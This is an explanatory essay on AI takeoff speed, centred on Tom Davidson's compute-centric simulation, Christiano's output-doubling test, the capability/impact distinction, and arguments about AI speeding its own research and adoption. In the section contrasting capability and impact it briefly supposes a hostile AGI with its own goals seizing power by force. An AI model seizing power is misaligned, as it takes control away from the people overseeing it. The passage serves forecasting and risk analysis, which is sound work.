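# Does the speed of AI takeoff depend on how fast AI can improve and deploy itself?

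## The claim, and the difference between capability and impact

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing a sizeable share of human cognitive work to doing all of it, or to transforming the world. Guesses about its length range from minutes to centuries. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* classifies a takeoff as slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Bostrom measured from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Much of the later debate uses definitions from the researchers Tom Davidson and Paul Christiano, who start measuring earlier, when AI still falls short of people in some respects but already does a great deal of valuable work. They think forecasters disagree most about the period that begins there.

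The *Takeoff speeds report* (Davidson, 2023) lists practical reasons why the length of a takeoff matters. A fast takeoff leaves less time to respond between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return. It also gives AI progress less time to spread around the world, so one company or state is more likely to end up far ahead of the rest.

One view is that takeoff is fast if AI can speed up both its own improvement and its own adoption, and slow if either depends on things AI cannot speed up. These might include the time needed to build a chip factory, a regulator's schedule, or the months of experience a newcomer needs in a job. The claim involves both capability, which is what AI can do, and impact, which is what it changes in the world. People who argue about takeoff often have only one of these in mind.

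Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff. Capability takeoff is how quickly AI's cognitive abilities improve as AI systems collectively approach and pass human intelligence. "Cognitive" here is broad and includes any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. A plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts, as do the moment-to-moment decisions about how to use the wrench, but physically turning it does not. AI that can do virtually all such tasks as well as a human professional is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Impact takeoff is how quickly AI's effect on the world goes from significant to transformative. For the economy, Davidson defines a significant effect as adding about $5 trillion a year to world output, and a transformative one as raising the growth rate roughly tenfold.

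A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can be faster than the other. Impact takeoff might be slower if regulation, safety worries and other obstacles keep very capable AI out of the economy and ease only over many decades. It could be faster if deployment delays shrink as AI improves. Suppose one system takes six years to spread through the economy, and a much stronger one, finished four years later, takes only two and a half. Their economic effects would then arrive just six months apart. Davidson gives an extreme example of a faster impact takeoff, in which regulation keeps AI's economic effect close to zero until an AGI with its own goals seizes power by force.

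Davidson's own forecast depends on whether the AGI is well-behaved or hostile. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a companion post to the report, he weakly expects a well-behaved AGI's economic impact to lag behind its capability. In that case, he expects AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of economic tasks to being able to do nearly all of them, but about ten years to go from actually doing 20% to doing nearly all. His reasons are that new technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures, that workers and organisations at risk of being displaced will resist, and that people will hesitate to hand decisions over to AI. If the AGI is hostile, he expects the reverse.

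The gap between capability and impact also differs by field. A law might keep AGI out of hospitals but not out of software research. A shortage of equipment might slow technology in general without preventing whoever controls the AGI from gaining a large military advantage. Davidson expects impact to follow capability closely in AI research, where he sees little regulation and a strong incentive to use whatever works.

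### How forecasters measure a takeoff

Christiano's 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" gives the best-known measure of impact. It calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be much faster than recent growth. Output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, while at the recent rate of about 3% a year, doubling takes about 24 years.

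*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example of a takeoff that the test counts as slow even though AI goes from negligible to dominant in about five years. The example assumes that AI output simply adds to human output and triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much, which raises the total from two units to four. Four years before that doubling begins, AI produces about one eightieth of human output, so AI alone almost doubles the total over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the takeoff counts as fast. The first one-year doubling then begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and AI has added little more than a tenth to the economy in the four years before.

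Davidson turns the test into a scale by taking the ratio between successive doubling times. Doubling times of 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, for example, give ratios of 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. In the historical estimates he uses, the doublings between 1100 and 1913, which include the industrial revolution, have ratios between 2 and 3, and every doubling since has had a ratio below 2. His best guess for AI is a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, which would be a sharper acceleration than industrialisation but not a near-instant jump.

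Davidson also uses a simpler measure, the time world output takes to go from growing 5% a year to growing 20%. Growth of 5% is well above the recent rate (world output last grew faster than that in 2006), and at 20% he expects people to struggle to keep up with events. Both thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and the shorter summary of the work on the website of Open Philanthropy, the foundation he wrote it for, uses 30% instead of 20%.

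Measures based on output have a more serious weakness, because output can grow much less than AI capability. Houses need bricks and land as well as thinking, so a tenfold increase in the number of AGIs could raise output by far less than twofold. Output figures also lag, and dangerous abilities could exist long before growth speeds up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that AI will overtake humanity abruptly, raised a related objection in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. He thinks law and bureaucracy already limit growth more than technology does. Designing a vaccine faster helps little when approval takes most of the time, and an AI that could build houses would face the same rules that stop people from building them. He therefore expects world output to stay on trend right up to an AI catastrophe. On that view, Christiano's test mostly measures how much institutions limit growth.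 Ajeya Cotra, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, suggests tracking physical technology as well. She would measure how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics make in each calendar year once AI automates the intellectual work of scientists and engineers.

Davidson measures capability by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighting each task by its share of all the money people earned in 2020. If people earned $50 trillion in total and $500 billion of it for checking documents, then checking documents weighs 1%. A 20%-AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive work by this weighting, and a 100%-AI could readily automate all of it. The time between the two is his main measure of takeoff. He starts at 20% because a single success such as self-driving vehicles might account for 5%, while at 50% the transformation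 might already have happened. Both milestones also require enough computing power to run enough copies to replace the people now doing the tasks.

### What "readily automate" takes for granted

Davidson counts a task as one AI can readily automate if the necessary engineering and changes to working routines would pay for themselves and organisations could complete them within a year if they made this a priority. He regards this as a measure of capability because firms need only be able to make the change. Even so, the one-year limit makes the measure depend partly on how quickly firms could deploy AI.

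For example, a clerk might check suppliers' invoices against orders, sort out discrepancies and release payments. If a model can match invoices well but the clerk's firm would need three years to put its records in order first, matching invoices at that firm fails the test. If the next model can cope with disorderly records and the firm could install it in four months, the task passes, even though the model is no better at matching. So the measure counts ease of adoption as part of capability. The phrase about priorities has the opposite effect, because it sets aside every firm that could adopt AI but would rather not. Because the definition mentions only engineering and routines, it leaves open how to count a task that the law reserves for a licensed person.

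The allowance also affects the length of takeoff. Automating part of a job is hard because its tasks depend on one another and firms have organised the work around one person who knows all of it. Reorganising that work normally takes far longer than a year. A model that could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work after twenty years of reorganisation is therefore not a 20%-AI, and the first system to qualify has to be closer to a full replacement for a worker. Davidson notes that the difficulty of partial automation narrows the distance between 20%-AI and 100%-AI. Slow institutions can therefore make capability takeoff look faster. He also puts the chance of getting from 20%-AI to 100%-AI in less than a year at about one in four, in which case 100%-AI could arrive before firms had finished installing 20%-AI.

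### Two loops and where they meet

The clerk's job can also illustrate the two feedback effects that the claim relies on. In the improvement loop, better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Suppose the current model matches invoices well but handles disputes with suppliers badly. Researchers at the company that built it use it to write code and run experiments for its successor, so they find better training methods sooner. With those methods, the same chips can train a stronger model, which takes over more of the research, and a later model in this sequence can handle the disputes. The clerk's employer plays no part in this process. Progress can be fast overall even if each step is small. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

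The deployment loop begins with the employer. Before the model can do the clerk's work, someone has to connect it to the accounting software, write down the exceptions the clerk knows by heart, satisfy the auditors, and decide who is responsible for a wrong payment. People have to do all of this for a weak model, but a stronger one can write the connecting software, work out the exceptions from old correspondence, and draft the controls the auditors want, so the next firm needs less time. However, no model can accept legal liability for the firm, and much of the dispute is about how much of the delay comes from steps like that.

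Adoption then feeds back into improvement in two ways. The firm pays for the service, and the fees from many such firms buy computing power for training the next model. The work also generates experience, such as a record of which payments the staff had to correct. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) describes adoption as the source of the revenue, feedback and knowledge of demand that support investment in the next generation of research and infrastructure. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* adds that the company's revenue has tracked its computing power. In both, OpenAI is describing its own strategy and has a product to sell. The correlation also doesn't show which causes which, since more chips let a company serve more customers and more customers let it buy more chips. Davidson's model includes a broader version of the funding effect, in which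 automation raises world output and spending on training rises with it.

Developers can also raise money without adoption. Investors may pay for the next model because a demonstration impressed them, and Davidson estimates how fast takeoff would be if people used AI only for demonstrations. As long as investors are willing, the improvement loop can run with hardly any help from the deployment loop. If AI turns out to need experience from real workplaces, that will be harder to replace than the money from adoption.

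Christiano expects AI to get gradually better at both deploying and improving itself. He argues that current AI is slow to deploy and powerful AI will be fast, so AI in between will take an intermediate time. Similarly, he argues that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees about the order but denies that it implies gradual progress. His example is a nuclear pile, where raising the number of successors each neutron produces from 0.999 to 1.001 turns a reaction that dies down into a runaway one.

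### Determined or merely influenced

There are three views on where the delay lies. The first is that AI deploys itself, because a sufficiently capable system would fit into existing jobs much as a skilled immigrant does and would take over the work that now makes adoption slow. The second is that institutions set the pace. *AGI is not a milestone*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that even AGI would not shock the economy, because diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and professions, takes decades. The third is that AI must be deployed in order to learn. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises this possibility by asking what follows if nobody can develop AGI in an ivory tower. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI risk now expect AGI soon and a transformed world much later, which makes sense only if capability and impact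 are separate.

Whether any of these views refutes the claim depends on how strong the claim is. The weaker version is that the two loops *influence* takeoff speed, so that stronger loops mean a shorter takeoff, other things being equal. Few participants in the debate would deny this. The stronger version is that the loops *determine* takeoff speed, so that differences in law, chip supply or the difficulty of the remaining problems would matter little. The part of the claim that rests on the word "either" is close to a truism when applied to impact, because AI that nobody can adopt quickly cannot transform the economy quickly. It is a substantive thesis when applied to capability, and it fails if laboratories can keep improving AI with investors' money and little experience from outside.

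Davidson, who has done the most to quantify the feedback, calls the difference in difficulty between 20%-AI and 100%-AI "probably the biggest determinant" of takeoff speed, so he does not hold the strong version of the claim. In his simulations, AI's own contribution cuts the time between the two by a factor of about 2.5. That is a large effect, but the feedback loops do not determine how much harder 100%-AI is to develop than 20%-AI.

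## Davidson's model of AI speeding up its own development

Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model to estimate how much the improvement loop shortens a takeoff. It is a computer simulation of economic growth, and its main result is the number of years between 20%-AI and 100%-AI. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that the model combines two earlier approaches. One is Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors framework, which estimates how much computation it would take to train AGI by comparing AI with brains and other biological systems. The other is work by economists such as Aghion, Jones and Jones on how growth changes as machines take over more of an economy's tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI wrote the code and published *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which presents a website where anyone can enter their own assumptions and see how the results change.

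The model's inputs date from 2022 and 2023, and many are guesses. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calls his investment figures "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The simulation is still useful for finding out which guesses the answer depends on.

### Distance and speed

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, models the length of a takeoff as a distance divided by a speed. He measures the distance in effective compute, which combines the computation used in a training run with the quality of the algorithms. Computation is counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. If a 2025 algorithm needs only a tenth as many FLOP as a 2020 algorithm to get the same result, each FLOP used with the newer algorithm counts as ten. The largest training run he knew of in mid-2022 took about 3e24 FLOP, a 3 followed by 24 zeros.

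For the largest training run at any time,

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

A developer can therefore make progress by spending more, buying better chips or finding better algorithms, and a doubling of any of the three has the same effect. When quantities multiply, their continuous growth rates add, so

takeoff time = ln(effective FLOP gap) ÷ (growth of spending + growth of FLOP per dollar + growth of efficiency),

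where ln is the natural logarithm. The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute 100%-AI needs than 20%-AI.

In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, a weaker AI needs 1e30 FLOP and an AGI needs 1e36, a million times more. Spending grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and efficiency at 40%, so effective compute grows at 110% a year. These rates compound continuously, so effective compute roughly triples each year instead of growing by a factor of 2.1. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, and dividing that by 1.1 gives 12.6 years to cross the gap.

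Davidson's median gap is much narrower, at 10,000 times, and he expects faster growth. He writes in the companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, that effective compute will probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and could grow a hundredfold. Crossing a gap of 10,000 times takes 5.7 years at fivefold annual growth and two years at a hundredfold.

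These calculations assume a constant speed. The simulation recalculates the speed at every step because it changes as AI takes over more of the work.

### The width of the gap

Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, AGI would take 1e36 FLOP to train and 20%-AI would take 1e32. His AGI estimate is ten times Cotra's median for transformative AI because he thinks AGI is harder to build. His estimates for AGI and 20%-AI differ by a factor of 10,000, but he considers any factor from 10 to 100 million plausible.

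The range is wide because the evidence is indirect. Davidson thought that a model with 300 times the effective compute of the best in 2022, or about 1e27 FLOP, would still fall short of 20%-AI. The gap between 20%-AI and AGI is therefore at most nine orders of magnitude if AGI takes 1e36 FLOP, and narrower if it takes less.

He also looked at how quickly language models had improved. GPT-3 took about 300 times more effective compute than its predecessor, GPT-2. He guessed that two more increases of that size would take AI from doing a fifth of language tasks to doing all of them, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Extrapolations by the researcher Lukas Finnveden gave a similar answer, with language models needing four or five orders of magnitude less computation to reach 90% on the easiest of a set of benchmarks than on the hardest. Tasks in the economy vary more than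 benchmarks do, which would widen the gap.

Comparisons with brains suggest a narrower gap between AI that can automate a fifth of cognitive work and AI that can automate all of it. From studies of brain volume and IQ, Davidson estimated that a brain 10% larger adds 4.5 IQ points. Compounded up to a brain ten times larger, that adds about 110 points, enough to raise an IQ of 45 to 155. A model ten times larger needs about 100 times more training computation, so the gap would be only two orders of magnitude. This is weak evidence because it extrapolates far beyond any human brain, assumes that the correlation is causal, and puts intelligence on a single scale. Abilities can be much more uneven than a single scale implies. Calculators, for example, outdo everyone at arithmetic and can do nothing else. If AI is similarly uneven, it could automate a fifth of cognitive work long before it can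 automate the rest.

The difficulty of automating part of a job has the opposite effect, and a small example in the *Takeoff speeds report* shows how strong that effect could be. Suppose the economy consists of 100 basic tasks, every job needs 90 of them, and a firm can't use AI in a job until it can do 80 of those 90. If AI masters the tasks one by one in random order, firms can't use it in the typical job until it has mastered about 89 of the 100. Soon afterwards it can do every job completely. Davidson weighted this consideration and the differences between tasks equally, and both more heavily than the comparisons with brains. He arrived at four orders of magnitude partly by taking a weighted average of the estimates, but the weights are his own judgement.

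### Investment and research without help from AI

Davidson first estimated how fast people could cross the gap if they used AI only for demonstrations. He expected investment to jump once governments, investors and large technology firms "wake up" to what AI could earn, which he guessed would happen when AI could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. Global spending on chips would then grow about 22% a year, doubling roughly every three years. He based this growth rate partly on the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory and partly on munitions production in the Second World War, which mostly grew 20% to 45% a year.

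Developers can also put a larger share of the world's chips into a single training run. Davidson guessed that this share would grow about 75% a year until the largest run used about a tenth of the world's computation. In 2022 he thought the share had room to grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but he expected only a factor of 10 to 100 to remain by 2030, because training runs would grow faster than the supply of chips. He imagined one company buying most of a year's output from the chipmaker TSMC or the chip designer Nvidia and making its largest run 100 times larger. If the gap is only a factor of 100, that purchase alone could be enough to cross it, and takeoff would be very fast even without any feedback from AI. This becomes less likely if developers scale up before 20%-AI arrives, because they will have used up the room to grow.

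Research improves chips and algorithms, but it gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. Davidson represented this with a semi-endogenous growth model, in which progress slows down unless research effort keeps growing. His central assumption is that each time the total research effort so far doubles, the technology improves by *r* doublings. Each doubling of the technology therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before.

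He estimated *r* for chips from spending on semiconductor research. Between 2006 and 2022, cumulative spending grew at 5.4% a year, while the computation a dollar could buy on graphics processors, the chips developers use for AI, grew at 28%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an *r* of 5.2, so each doubling of computation per dollar takes about 14% more effort than the last.

Davidson estimated *r* for algorithms using ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. The computation needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020, which is a 52% growth rate in efficiency, while research input grew at roughly 20%. That gives an *r* of about 2.5. He halved it to 1.25 because researchers get quick, clear feedback on ImageNet and would probably make slower progress on a kind of system nobody had built before. With an *r* of 1.25, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency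 takes about 74% more effort than the last. The estimate depends a good deal on this correction, which he had to make by judgement, and in the simulations he let *r* range from 0.8 to 5.

Extra money takes time to have an effect because progress depends on cumulative effort, and doubling a field's annual budget does not immediately double its total spending to date. Davidson expected growth in annual spending on hardware research to rise from about 5% to 17%, but growth in cumulative spending would take about eight years to reach even 10%.

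Adding this up, he found that effective compute would grow by a factor of about 5 a year at first, and about 2.5 a year once the largest run could no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips. At those rates, a 10,000-fold gap would take about eight years to cross. The full simulation includes further delays, such as the time to manufacture newly designed chips, and crossing the gap in it takes about 12 years with automation switched off.

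### When AI does part of the research

In the simulation, AI takes over a task when two conditions are met: someone has completed a training run large enough to produce an AI that can do the task, and there is enough computing power to run the copies needed to replace the people doing it. Davidson found that the second condition rarely causes a delay, because anyone with enough computing power to train such an AI can usually run many copies of it.

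If a research team divides its time equally among ten tasks and AI automates two of them, the team has 1.25 times as much time for each of the other eight. If AI automates four, the team has 1.67 times as much time for each of the other six. These are minimum gains, since they assume that AI only matches what people used to produce on the tasks it takes over.

AI could also produce far more on its own tasks than people did, but the extra output helps less and less while people still do the rest of the work. Economists model this with a production function, in which one parameter sets how well more of one task can make up for less of another. With Davidson's best guess for that parameter, automating a share *x* of the tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1−*x*) and 1/(1−*x*)³. Automating 20% of tasks gives between 1.25 and 1.95 times the output, and automating 40% gives between 1.67 and 4.6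 times. For research, these are the immediate gains, and they shrink later because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner.

A simpler version of the model, without these bottlenecks, shows when AI becomes more important than additional researchers. In it,

research input = *L*^(1−*f*) × *C*^*f*,

where *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is the effective compute running AI researchers and *f* is the share of tasks AI has taken over. If *C* grows at 100% a year, AI adds *f* × 100% to the growth of research input. When *f* is a quarter, that equals the 25% growth Davidson expected in human effort on software. Bottlenecks delay the crossover, and he thought about 35% of tasks might be more realistic. For spending on chips, where AI helps by enlarging the whole economy, the crossover comes at about 45% even without bottlenecks.

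Automation then speeds up further automation in two ways. More effective compute allows larger training runs, which produce AI that can do more kinds of research task. It also lets developers run more copies of AI on each task AI already does. This feedback is faster for algorithms than for chips, since developers can immediately run a better algorithm on all their existing chips but have to wait for factories to produce a better chip. Davidson also assumed that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than other work. By the time AI could readily do 20% of tasks in the economy, it might already have taken over 40% of the tasks in AI research.

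Including automation in the model shortens takeoff in Davidson's best-guess scenario from about 12 years to about five. From this, he estimates that AI's own contribution makes takeoff about 2.5 times faster.

#### What happens once AI does all of it

In the same equations, algorithms can keep improving at an accelerating rate with no additional chips if *r* is greater than 1. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double the total research effort so far. If *r* is above 1, algorithms become more than twice as efficient, so the same chips can run more than 2,000 researchers. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but more than twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes less than a year. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

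Davidson's estimate of 1.25 is slightly above this threshold, and the bottom of his range, 0.8, is below it. The uncorrected ImageNet figure of 2.5 is well above it. The reasoning also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which the full model includes.

Davidson expected the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency after AGI to be quick in any case. He assumed that 20,000 good researchers were doubling efficiency every two years in 2022, or once per 40,000 years of work, and that a doubling would take 100 times as much work by the time of AGI. The computing power from a fairly cheap AGI training run could support about 100 million AI researchers, who would finish those four million years of work in a few weeks. He therefore guessed that AI far beyond human ability would follow AGI in less than a year, although experiments or long training runs could slow this down.

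### The results

The inputs are too uncertain to rely on a single best-guess scenario, so Davidson and Epoch AI ran the simulation 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range. They redrew any combination that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This lowered the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. They also repeated the simulations with a median of 1e31 FLOP for AGI instead of 1e36. Davidson then adjusted the main results by hand to get his own probabilities.

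| Chance that takeoff is shorter than the time shown | Simulation, AGI at about 1e36 FLOP | Simulation, AGI at about 1e31 FLOP | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.7 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 1.7 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 3.9 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 6.1 years | 20 years |

Davidson's own view is more spread out than the simulation's results because he adjusted them in both directions. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in capability, which the simulation can't produce. He also made takeoffs about 30% longer in general, because collecting data, introducing AI into research and moving people to new tasks all take time.

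All these figures start when AI could readily automate 20% of tasks in the whole economy. The simulation's median rises from 2.9 years to 4.3 if it is measured from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks instead, because AI reaches 20% of research tasks earlier.

Takeoff is faster if AGI is easier to build, for two reasons. First, the gap between 20%-AI and AGI can't be wider than the gap between current systems and AGI, which is smaller if AGI is easier to build. Second, developers would reach 20%-AI while their largest training runs still used a small share of the world's chips, so they could scale up quickly from there.

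### Why the width of the gap matters more than the loops

Davidson's sensitivity analysis gives some support to his view that takeoff speed depends most on the gap in difficulty. When he varied one input at a time, the computation needed to train AGI had the largest effect and the effective FLOP gap had the second largest. The two are closely connected because the first limits the second. The slowdown in research when more people work in parallel ranked third, and *r* for algorithms ranked fourth. Epoch AI describes this analysis as superficial, and it does miss the effects of changing inputs together, but the ranking fits the arithmetic.

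AI's help with its own development shortens Davidson's best-guess takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. The gap could plausibly be anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude, so at any given speed the widest gap would take eight times as long to cross as the narrowest. According to Davidson's simple calculation, people could cross a gap of two orders of magnitude in two or three years without AI's help. In his full simulation, a gap of four orders takes about five years even with that help. The simple calculation gives crossings about a third faster than the full simulation, but the narrower gap still takes less time after correcting for this.

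The loops therefore affect how fast AI crosses the gap, while the gap's width depends mostly on how much harder the remaining tasks are. Someone who accepts all of Davidson's assumptions about AI accelerating research could still expect a takeoff of 15 years if they think the last tasks will be extremely hard, and someone who rejects the feedback could expect a takeoff of two years.

The width of the gap and the speed of crossing it are not completely independent, however. Running a model for longer, or running many copies and choosing the best answer, can make up for a smaller training run. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best improved results as much as using a model 30 times larger. Davidson calculated that by the time anyone could train AGI with 1e36 FLOP, there would be enough computing power to run about ten trillion copies. Using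 some of that power to help weaker systems could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude. Progress in chips and algorithms would then narrow the gap as well as speed up progress across it.

If the computation needed for AGI stays fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but also brings AGI sooner, because 20%-AI arrives earlier and starts helping with research earlier. In Davidson's experiments with the model, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delayed 100%-AI by about three years. So evidence that AI already does useful research doesn't by itself point to a fast takeoff, since it might only mean that takeoff began early.

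### Why output grows less than research

In the Full Takeoff Model, automation increases economic output much less than it increases research. Machines, buildings and other equipment perform a fixed share of tasks that neither people nor AI can take over. In a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson says that unlimited cognitive labour would raise GDP only about fourfold if equipment and technology stayed the same. In his later summary, he puts the limit at about sixfold, which he calls a wild guess. In the same summary, unlimited AGIs speed up hardware research about a hundredfold before a shortage of equipment stops them.

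Davidson arrived at this difference by imagining billions of copies of the cleverest people, all thinking a hundred times faster. He thought they would speed up research enormously but could increase the supply of goods and services much less until they had invented better technology. The argument is plausible, but it rests on intuition, and the hundredfold figure would be too high if AI research needs a lot of computing power for experiments. In the model, that computing power plays the role in software research that equipment plays elsewhere.

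The economy can keep growing after it has quadrupled, because the limit applies only while equipment and technology stay fixed, and a larger economy builds more equipment. A decade before full automation, world output in the median simulation doubles about every 21 years. The doubling time falls to 8.4 years when full automation is five years away, and to 0.7 years in the final year.

Davidson thinks those growth rates are too high, because the model has no delay between developing AI and using it. In the model, AI does a task as soon as it could readily do so and there are enough chips. The simulation therefore doesn't cover a slow deployment loop, and it isn't evidence that AI would spread through the economy quickly. Davidson's estimate of about three years for capability is close to the simulation's median, but his estimate of about ten years for actual deployment, if the AGI is well-behaved,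 is a judgement he made outside the model.

Leaving out the adoption delay also affects the model's capability results, since AI can't help with research until researchers use it. Davidson expected this effect to be small, because AI laboratories and chip designers can use AI internally without winning over customers. The omission matters more for funding, since slow adoption would hold back the economic growth that pays for larger training runs in the model. Investors could make up the difference, but the model includes no explanation of their behaviour. Spending speeds up once the 6% threshold is passed, whether or not anyone has made a profit.

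### Objections to the model

The most basic objection to Davidson's model is that it measures progress towards AGI in computation. Davidson assumed that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, if experts had had a few years to experiment with it. Every later idea then counts as a reduction in the computation needed. That works for ideas that make training more efficient, but it works badly for an idea that makes possible something no amount of computation could have achieved before. If AGI depends on an idea like that, the gap doesn't include the time needed to find it. Davidson stated the assumption openly and treated AGI as the result of improving and scaling up existing methods.

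The model also leaves out data. Davidson acknowledged that takeoff would be slower if developers needed large amounts of new data or training environments that were slow to build. If these were quick to produce, takeoff could be faster than in the model. He suggested a combined gap that developers could cross with either more computation or better data, but some of the reasons for expecting fast growth in computation don't apply to data. Unlike the other inputs, the supply of high-quality data was not doubling every one to three years in 2023.

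Another difficulty is that the model uses a fixed list of tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, while real economies create new ones. As automation makes some work cheap, people also spend a growing share of their money on the rest. This is called the Baumol effect, and it could leave human work limiting the pace even after AI has taken over most of the original list. Davidson replies that his production function already captures much of this, because tasks AI can't do become more important as automated ones become abundant, and that this can also stand in for the arrival of new tasks. His reply is a good one if new tasks are about as hard for AI as old ones, but if people mostly move into work that is especially hard for AI, the gap should be wider than he made it.

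Astral Codex Ten describes the model's starting point as AI that can do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value. This can also mislead, because the model counts tasks rather than jobs. AI could take over a fifth of everyone's tasks without completely replacing anyone, and that takeoff would look quite different from one in which a fifth of workers had lost their jobs.

Trent Kannegieter presented his criticisms of the model to Davidson, who encouraged him to publish them. His *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* offers five arguments for expecting AGI later than 2043, the median date in Davidson's simulations. That median is about ten years earlier than the one Bio Anchors gave with the same assumptions about training. A later date doesn't always mean a slower takeoff. If AGI is harder to develop, it would usually arrive later and takeoff would be slower, but a narrower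 gap would delay AGI and make takeoff faster.

Some omissions make the model's predicted takeoff too slow. In the model, AI speeds up research only on chips and algorithms, so it leaves out how faster invention would affect the wider economy. Davidson thought this would at first matter less than AI producing goods and services directly. The model also can't represent sudden jumps in AI progress. He gave about a 6% chance that, around human level, AI would make a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress, and he found the specific arguments for such a jump unconvincing.

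### How the 2023 numbers have aged

In the best-guess scenario, where AGI takes 1e36 FLOP to train, full automation arrives in 2044 after a takeoff of about five years, which puts 20%-AI at about 2039. An estimate of current systems' effective compute, based on the trends Davidson cited, gives a rough check on that date. He put the growth of the largest training runs at about tenfold every two years. At that rate, they would grow from 3e24 FLOP in July 2022 to about 4e26 by October 2026.

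Algorithms have also improved since 2020. Davidson assumed that their efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, which makes them about six times more efficient after six and a half years. He considered this cautious, since most measurements in particular fields gave doubling times of one to two years. If efficiency doubled every year, the improvement would be about ninetyfold. With these two rates, effective compute in late 2026 would be between 2e27 and 4e28 FLOP.

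That is still 3,000 to 40,000 times less than the 1e32 he assumed for 20%-AI. If both trends continued, the largest runs would reach that level between about 2031 and 2034, well before 2039, although developers would need enormous amounts of money and chips to keep up a tenfold increase every two years. The estimate is based on old trends, not on measurements of an actual model. If the largest run in 2026 were ten times bigger than the trend implies, both the low and high estimates would be ten times higher. The estimate also leaves out the gains from letting models think for longer. If these are worth as much as three orders of magnitude, the upper end of Davidson's range, the high estimate comes within a factor of three of 1e32.

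If AGI instead takes 1e31 FLOP, a gap of three or four orders of magnitude puts 20%-AI at 1e27 or 1e28, which the largest training runs of 2026 should already have reached or be close to. In 2022 Davidson thought that 1e27 would not be enough for 20%-AI and that 1e28 probably wouldn't be either, though he said he would lower those figures if AGI turned out to be easier.

Current systems can therefore help decide between the two versions. If they can already readily automate about a fifth of cognitive work, then 1e32 was much too high for 20%-AI, and 1e36 was probably too high for AGI. The simulation with the lower requirement, with its median takeoff of 1.7 years, would then be the better guide. If they are nowhere near a fifth, the lower requirement is hard to defend unless the gap is very narrow. Benchmark scores can't settle this, because Davidson's definition also requires that firms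 could profitably deploy the AI within a year.

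## The view that capable AI would speed up its own adoption

Davidson thinks his simulation overstates economic growth because it leaves out the delay in adopting AI. Other writers think AGI would spread almost without delay. They argue that capable people find work and fit into organisations by themselves, and that AGI would be able to do the same. If these writers are right, the deployment loop becomes very strong once AI is good enough, and impact takeoff follows closely behind capability takeoff.

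### The immigrant analogy

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares AGI to a skilled immigrant. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, quotes Byrnes's reply to people who expect AI to spread slowly because new technologies usually do. Byrnes asks how "highly-skilled, experienced, and entrepreneurial immigrant humans manage to integrate into the economy immediately", and says AGI will be able to do whatever they do to integrate.

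The argument's premise is that skilled and enterprising immigrants quickly find a place in an economy. They do this mainly through their own abilities, since nobody redesigns the economy before they arrive. AGI would have the same abilities, so it wouldn't have to wait decades for firms to adopt it.

An ordinary technology needs people who know how to use it and people who decide to use it. A firm that buys accounting software has to train its staff, whereas a firm that hires an accountant expects the accountant to learn the software. AGI would be like the accountant because it could fill an existing job without anyone else having to learn how to use it. It might also start its own firms, so it wouldn't have to wait for existing firms to adopt it. People who accept the analogy still expect some training on the job, but they think it would take weeks or months.

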